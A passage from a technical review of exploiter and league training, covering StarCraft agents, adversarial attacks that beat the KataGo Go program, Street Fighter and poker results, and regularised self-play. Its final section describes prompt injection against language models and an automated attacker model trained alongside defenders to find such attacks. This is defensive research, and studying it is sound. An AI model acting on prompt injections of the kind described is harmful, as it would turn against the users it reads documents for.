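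Huang and colleagues did not test the finished agent by freezing it and training a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. In *Reinforcement Learning*, exploiters trained this way eventually won more than half their games against the policies from every training method compared, including the league's. The same test on ROA-Star would have taken a lot of compute, but it could have searched for weaknesses over millions of games instead of 60.

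### Several main agents, or faster exploiters

Wang and colleagues used an early version of the exploitative exploiter, called agent branching, in their program SCC (StarCraft Commander). Branching saved computing time, which they used to train three main agents instead of one. Two started from the supervised agent, about 15 days apart, and the third branched off the first late in training. The two with the same starting point still came to play differently, because each joined the league when it contained different opponents.

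Having several main agents gives each one more varied opponents. It also makes the program harder to study, because SCC picked one of its three at random for each test game. At various points in training, SCC played five games against each of four people ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster. It won every series, but one by only 3–2. Wang and colleagues asked for surprise attacks in some games and reported that SCC handled them well. In June 2020, SCC beat two leading professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each.

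These results are even less informative about exploitability than ROA-Star's. Four wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate as low as 40%, and neither professional had more than two games to learn from. Wang and colleagues also published no comparison with a league that had ordinary exploiters or a single main agent.

Bairamian and colleagues instead used the main agent's own value estimates to train exploiters faster, a method they called the Minimax Exploiter. In For Honor, the best main agent from a league using this method won between 66% and 80% of its duels against the best main agents from leagues using three other kinds of exploiter. Each league was run three times, but only its best main agent was compared, so the results do not show how reliably the method works. The duels were also all between main agents. Training a new exploiter against each finished agent would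 have tested robustness better.

The Minimax Exploiter needs no list of human strategies, which helps in a new game. But it relies on the main agent's judgment of positions, which is likely to be worst in the positions the agent has seen least, and neglected strategies lead to those positions. In a version of Atari Boxing, a simple reward for each punch landed trained exploiters faster than the Minimax Exploiter's reward did. When people already know what a good attack looks like, rewarding it directly may work better.

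### StarCraft research since ROA-Star

No one seems to have trained a StarCraft II league on ROA-Star's scale since. Recent studies have mostly used smaller tasks or different kinds of agents. *Two-Bridge* (2026) trains agents from scratch on consumer hardware, in small scenarios that combine finding a route with fighting. Its training runs last 10 million steps, about 1/4,000 as many as ROA-Star's main agent had. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) covers the full game, but its players are language models. It ranks them by five games for each race in every pairing, which is too few to find a rare weakness.

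*Efficient Parallel Design for Self-Play in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) presents a method closer to league training. The method trains several policies at once, with the newest ones exploring more and the older ones concentrating on what already works. One of the paper's tests uses small StarCraft II battles without bases or an economy. The other, AlphaStar888, uses the table of results between the 888 players in DeepMind's league. A method can do well on this table by choosing better among those players, but it cannot discover a strategy that none of them uses.

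## Does exploiter training remove weaknesses in other games and in language models?

Researchers have frozen agents for other games and trained new exploiters against them. The published work on AlphaStar and ROA-Star does not include this test. The agents tested were KataGo, a publicly available Go program, and small agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II. In both games, new exploiters beat agents that had already trained against exploiters. Some evidence also suggests that, in some games, self-play with suitable constraints does as well as training against a population of opponents.

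### Attacking a frozen Go program

The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo, which had by then trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single GPU. They trained a new program, the attacker, to beat this copy by playing against it.

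The attacker learned only from its own moves because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played against early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to the latest version with more and more search. AlphaStar's main exploiters also progress through old snapshots, but they have only about a day.

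The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, much as the Go exploiter of Timbers and colleagues had done. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

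They repeated the attack against KataGo with the new rule. In what is called the cyclic attack, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program examines before each move. KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits, but the attacker still won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million, at which a single move can take over an hour.

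The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then used the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% during most of the games it lost, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. This is a problem for exploiters that learn from the main agent's estimates, as the Minimax Exploiter does, because KataGo's estimates would have given almost no sign that the attack was working.

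The attack's success also depended on the version of KataGo. An attacker that beat the latest network could beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not an even earlier one. An attacker trained against that earliest network did poorly against the two later ones. Practice against old snapshots may have been similarly wasteful for AlphaStar's main exploiters.

### Patching the weakness

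From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against networks with this defence, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same attack.

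In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, whose developers had kept adding cyclic positions to its training. They also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. They trained a strong Go program that used a transformer instead, and a cyclic attack beat that too.

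The table converts the attackers' win rates into lower bounds on exploitability, ignoring draws.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 0 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
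| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The 47% win rate in the third row gives no lower bound above zero, because an opponent could win half its games by playing the same way KataGo does. But a program that plays Go poorly should win almost no games against KataGo, so a win rate near 50% for such a program reveals a serious weakness in KataGo.

Nearly all of the successful attacks were cyclic. The exception got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

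### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers chose the positions for its defence by hand. Tseng and colleagues also tried training an attacker and a defender in turns, a method closer to AlphaStar's league. The defender started as the 2022 KataGo network. In each of nine rounds, it played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender.

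Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It could usually beat the earlier attackers too, probably because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds.

The final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. The ninth attacker won up to 90% of its games against it, and 42% when the defender used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never met the earlier defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute and won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, so the defender's exploitability at that search level is at least 0.62.

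The nine rounds made the program harder to attack. The separate attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The original attacker had won 97.3% of games at that visit count against the undefended network.

Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. Those results alone would have made the defenders seem robust, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. AlphaStar's main exploiters may have declined for the same reason, but we can't determine that from the Go results.

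This only partly tested AlphaStar's method. Each attacker in the series continued training from the previous one, and all nine used variations of the cyclic attack, which a human would find about equally easy to defend against. AlphaStar resets its main exploiters to encourage them to find different attacks. But the separate attacker, which started from an early version of the original attacker, found another cyclic attack, so resets alone may not produce much variety.

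Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. AlphaStar's exploiters together used three times as much as its main agents. This suggests that searching for weaknesses can take far more computing power than defending against them, but the games are too different to show that AlphaStar needed more exploiters. Because defending against a known attack took little computing power, Tseng and colleagues thought that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They suggested finding faster ways to train varied attackers and trying PSRO or the regularised self-play described below.

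### New exploiters against a small league

An AlphaStar-style league has been tested this way in Street Fighter II. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning* gives the results, which Li, Ding and colleagues first published in *FightLadder* (2024). Two agents controlled the same character, Ryu, and received the game as a series of small images. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. There were no human games to imitate, so the league's agents started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

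The researchers also trained agents with several other methods. They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it with ordinary reinforcement learning until the exploiter stopped improving. The table shows how often the exploiters won, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the left | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the right | Training steps per side, in millions |
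|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% | Not given |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% | About 250 |
| Two agents learning against each other | 96% | 91% | 46 |
| The same, with one agent learning much more slowly | 96% | 90% | About 50 |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% | About 170 |
| League | 94% | 94% | About 640 |

Training against other learning agents made the policies slightly harder to exploit than training against the built-in opponent alone. The league's agents were no better overall than two agents learning against each other. They did 2 points better on the left and 3 points worse on the right, and results varied by up to 5 points between runs. The league also used about 14 times as many training steps. An exploiter win rate of 94% means an exploitability of at least 0.88.

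The league produced a player that was much stronger by Elo rating but almost as easy to exploit. Its best left-hand agent was rated 1,682, while the best right-hand agent from the pair that learned against each other was rated 1,164. With that gap, the league's agent would be expected to win about 95% of their games.

Someone who looked only at the league's own matches could also have thought that the left-hand main agent had few weaknesses. At one stage of training, it had a high win rate against every agent on the right, including the main exploiter, except the current right-hand main agent.

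People could beat the finished agents too. A simple plan of defending and using well-timed low kicks worked fairly consistently.

These agents were far weaker at their game than AlphaStar was at StarCraft. The built-in opponent beat most of them, and the researchers trained everything on a single server with eight GPUs. A larger league that started from human play might have done better, but the test shows that using AlphaStar's three types of agent is not enough to make an agent hard to exploit.

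### Self-play without a population

The Go and Street Fighter tests give only lower bounds on exploitability, because a better exploiter might have won more. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly when a game is small enough for a computer to work through every situation a player might face. They have often used Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and Leduc poker, which has six. But doing well in these games mostly requires very precise play in a few recurring situations.

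*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents programs that calculate exploitability in five larger games. One is a version of liar's dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see all of their opponent's moves. These games have millions of situations that a player can tell apart, yet each calculation takes less than two minutes. Go, Stratego, Street Fighter and StarCraft are still far too large for this.

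Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs. The methods included PSRO and a form of fictitious play, as well as one based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique widely used in poker. Three others were general-purpose policy gradient methods, which directly make a policy more likely to choose actions that do well. These three trained in self-play, without a population of past opponents, and none of the more specialised methods outperformed them.

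This is surprising because self-play can go round in circles. The explanation may lie in how the three methods limit each change to the policy. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the average value of the policy's actions against the current opponent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy ρ, which might choose evenly among all actions. The third penalises it for moving too far from the current policy πₜ in one step. α and η set the strength of the two penalties. Keeping a policy close to a reference is called regularisation.

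Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term helps. In the earlier example, a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper gains 0.25 on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25. If ρ gives each hand equal probability and we leave out the third term, the best policy plays each hand with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is that hand's average gain.

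| Penalty | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| α = 0.25 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.42 |
| α = 1 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 0.09 |

Without the penalty, the player switches entirely to paper, and the strategies keep cycling. With α = 1, the player moves towards paper but ends up much closer to choosing all three moves equally often. Repeating the step brings it closer still. With α = 0.25, the penalty is too weak and the new policy is more exploitable than the old one, although the third term could prevent this by making each step smaller.

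The example is unusually favourable because the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. In most games the reference policy isn't the equilibrium, and a constant pull towards it leads to a slightly different equilibrium. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium of this kind. "Best-iterate" means the result applies to the best policy found during training, which need not be the last one.

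AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play has a similar form, with the supervised agent as the reference policy, so AlphaStar already combined its league with some regularisation. In DeepMind's small-scale tests, this penalty raised the main agents' Elo by more than the two types of exploiter did together. Elo measures strength, so these gains don't show how much the penalty reduced exploitability.

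Regularised self-play has also worked in Stratego, a game much larger than the five that Rudolph and colleagues measured. Players hide the identity of their pieces from each other, and the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego through R-NaD, a method built around regularisation. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website and won nearly every match against other Stratego programs. A 2025 program cited in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reached a superhuman level in Stratego with self-play and search during the game.

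The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* also trained without a population, and without human games or extra rewards. It stayed at the top of the public ranking for one-on-one games during a two-month test.

These rankings, like AlphaStar's, don't measure exploitability, and KataGo was exploitable even though it was superhuman. Rudolph and colleagues' exact measurements are stronger evidence, but their games are tiny compared with StarCraft, and players don't have to discover strategies that work only after hundreds of correct actions. The study also did not test an AlphaStar-style league. R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, was among those that failed to beat the general-purpose methods, so its details may matter less than regularisation itself.

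### Varied opponents in drone racing and poker

Researchers now use leagues for purposes other than making an agent hard to exploit. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small racing drones to fly at up to 22 metres a second without hitting one another. Their agents practised against past versions of themselves and a fixed group of policies trained by other methods. Some of those policies ignored other drones.

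The researchers ran 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Agents from this league finished more often than any others, including those trained by fictitious self-play, which completed about 80% of their races. The league agents averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, only 0.03 seconds slower than agents trained to fly alone. Agents that had learned together in a fixed group avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of their races, because they had learned to fit in with particular partners.

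The league's agent finished all five real races against a five-time Swiss champion. The champion often crashed while trying to catch up, and so completed only 53% of the distance on average. Geles and colleagues did not test exploitability, and a rival trying to cause a crash might have found a way. Their results show that training against varied opponents can help an agent deal with unfamiliar ones, which is a more modest goal than removing exploitable weaknesses.

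In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to be the exploiter. An equilibrium strategy in poker can't lose on average, but it wins less than it could from a player who makes obvious mistakes. AlphaExploitem uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent to adapt its play. It trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and a set of deliberately weak players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds.

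The table gives its average winnings in Leduc poker, in big blinds per hand.

| Strategy | Weak players used in training | New weak players |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without access to earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |

About half of AlphaExploitem's winnings came from what it learned about its opponent during the session. It did just as well against weak players it had not played before. A perfect exploiter would have won about 1.5 big blinds per hand from the players used in training, and AlphaExploitem won roughly 70% of that.

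AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, which Murgoci and colleagues took as a sign that it could hold its own against strong opponents. But this is a weak test of whether others can exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but has an exploitability of 1. Murgoci and colleagues did not report AlphaExploitem's exploitability, although Leduc poker is small enough to calculate it for a strategy that ignores earlier hands. An agent that adapts may have an additional weakness, since an opponent could play badly for a while to mislead it and then change style.

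### Training attackers and defenders of language models together

Language models have a similar problem with prompt injections, which are pieces of text written to make a model act against the wishes of the person using it. A model may come across them when it reads web pages or emails for someone. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but attackers can then look for new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks automatically.

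GPT-Red acts as an exploiter. In each training exercise, a defending model works on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red may change one piece of the material the defender reads. It can test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules of the exercise, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task. Both models learn from the result, so GPT-Red always faces an improving defender.

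The attacker's and defender's rewards don't always sum to zero, because a defender could resist every attack by refusing to do anything and still fail at its task. The convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games therefore don't directly apply.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of supplying attacks to a defender in training. In the first, a frozen language model wrote the attacks. In the second, a frozen model could also test its attacks on the defender and improve them. In the third, the attacker trained together with the defender. The third method improved the defender's robustness fastest and to the highest level, as measured on attacks outside its training. During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new kind of attack and fell as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another.

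The experiment supports the idea behind AlphaStar's exploiters, that a defender benefits from attackers that keep searching for weaknesses. But it doesn't separate the effect of continuing to train the attacker from the effect of using more computing power overall, because a frozen attacker needs no training.

The reverse arrangement, training an attacker against a defender that doesn't change, also worked less well. These attackers became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a single method. Attackers that trained alongside improving defenders did not seem to forget what they had learned, since later versions were almost always better than earlier ones, even against old defenders.

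An attacker trained against only one defender often ended up with a narrow set of methods. Adding defenders that resisted different kinds of attack made the attacks more varied, because the attacker had to find out what each defender was vulnerable to. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to adjust to its opponent. AlphaStar's main exploiters faced three main agents, but could finish early only with a strategy that beat all three, which favours weaknesses the agents share.

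OpenAI trained GPT-Red against earlier models, using about as much compute as it used for the final reinforcement learning stage of its recent models. It then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. This is similar to adding a snapshot of an exploiter to AlphaStar's league.

GPT-5.6 resisted attacks much better than its predecessors. When Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red develop new attacks in situations taken from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for that competition. It did less well against GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on types of task that the researchers had left out of training, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

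GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during these tests, which made the tests harder than a replay of old attacks. But it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues did not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, KataGo stopped the old attacker in all 50 games, but lost nearly half its games after that attacker trained against the new defence. GPT-5.6 could prove similarly vulnerable to a retrained attacker, and Wallace and colleagues described robustness as far from solved.
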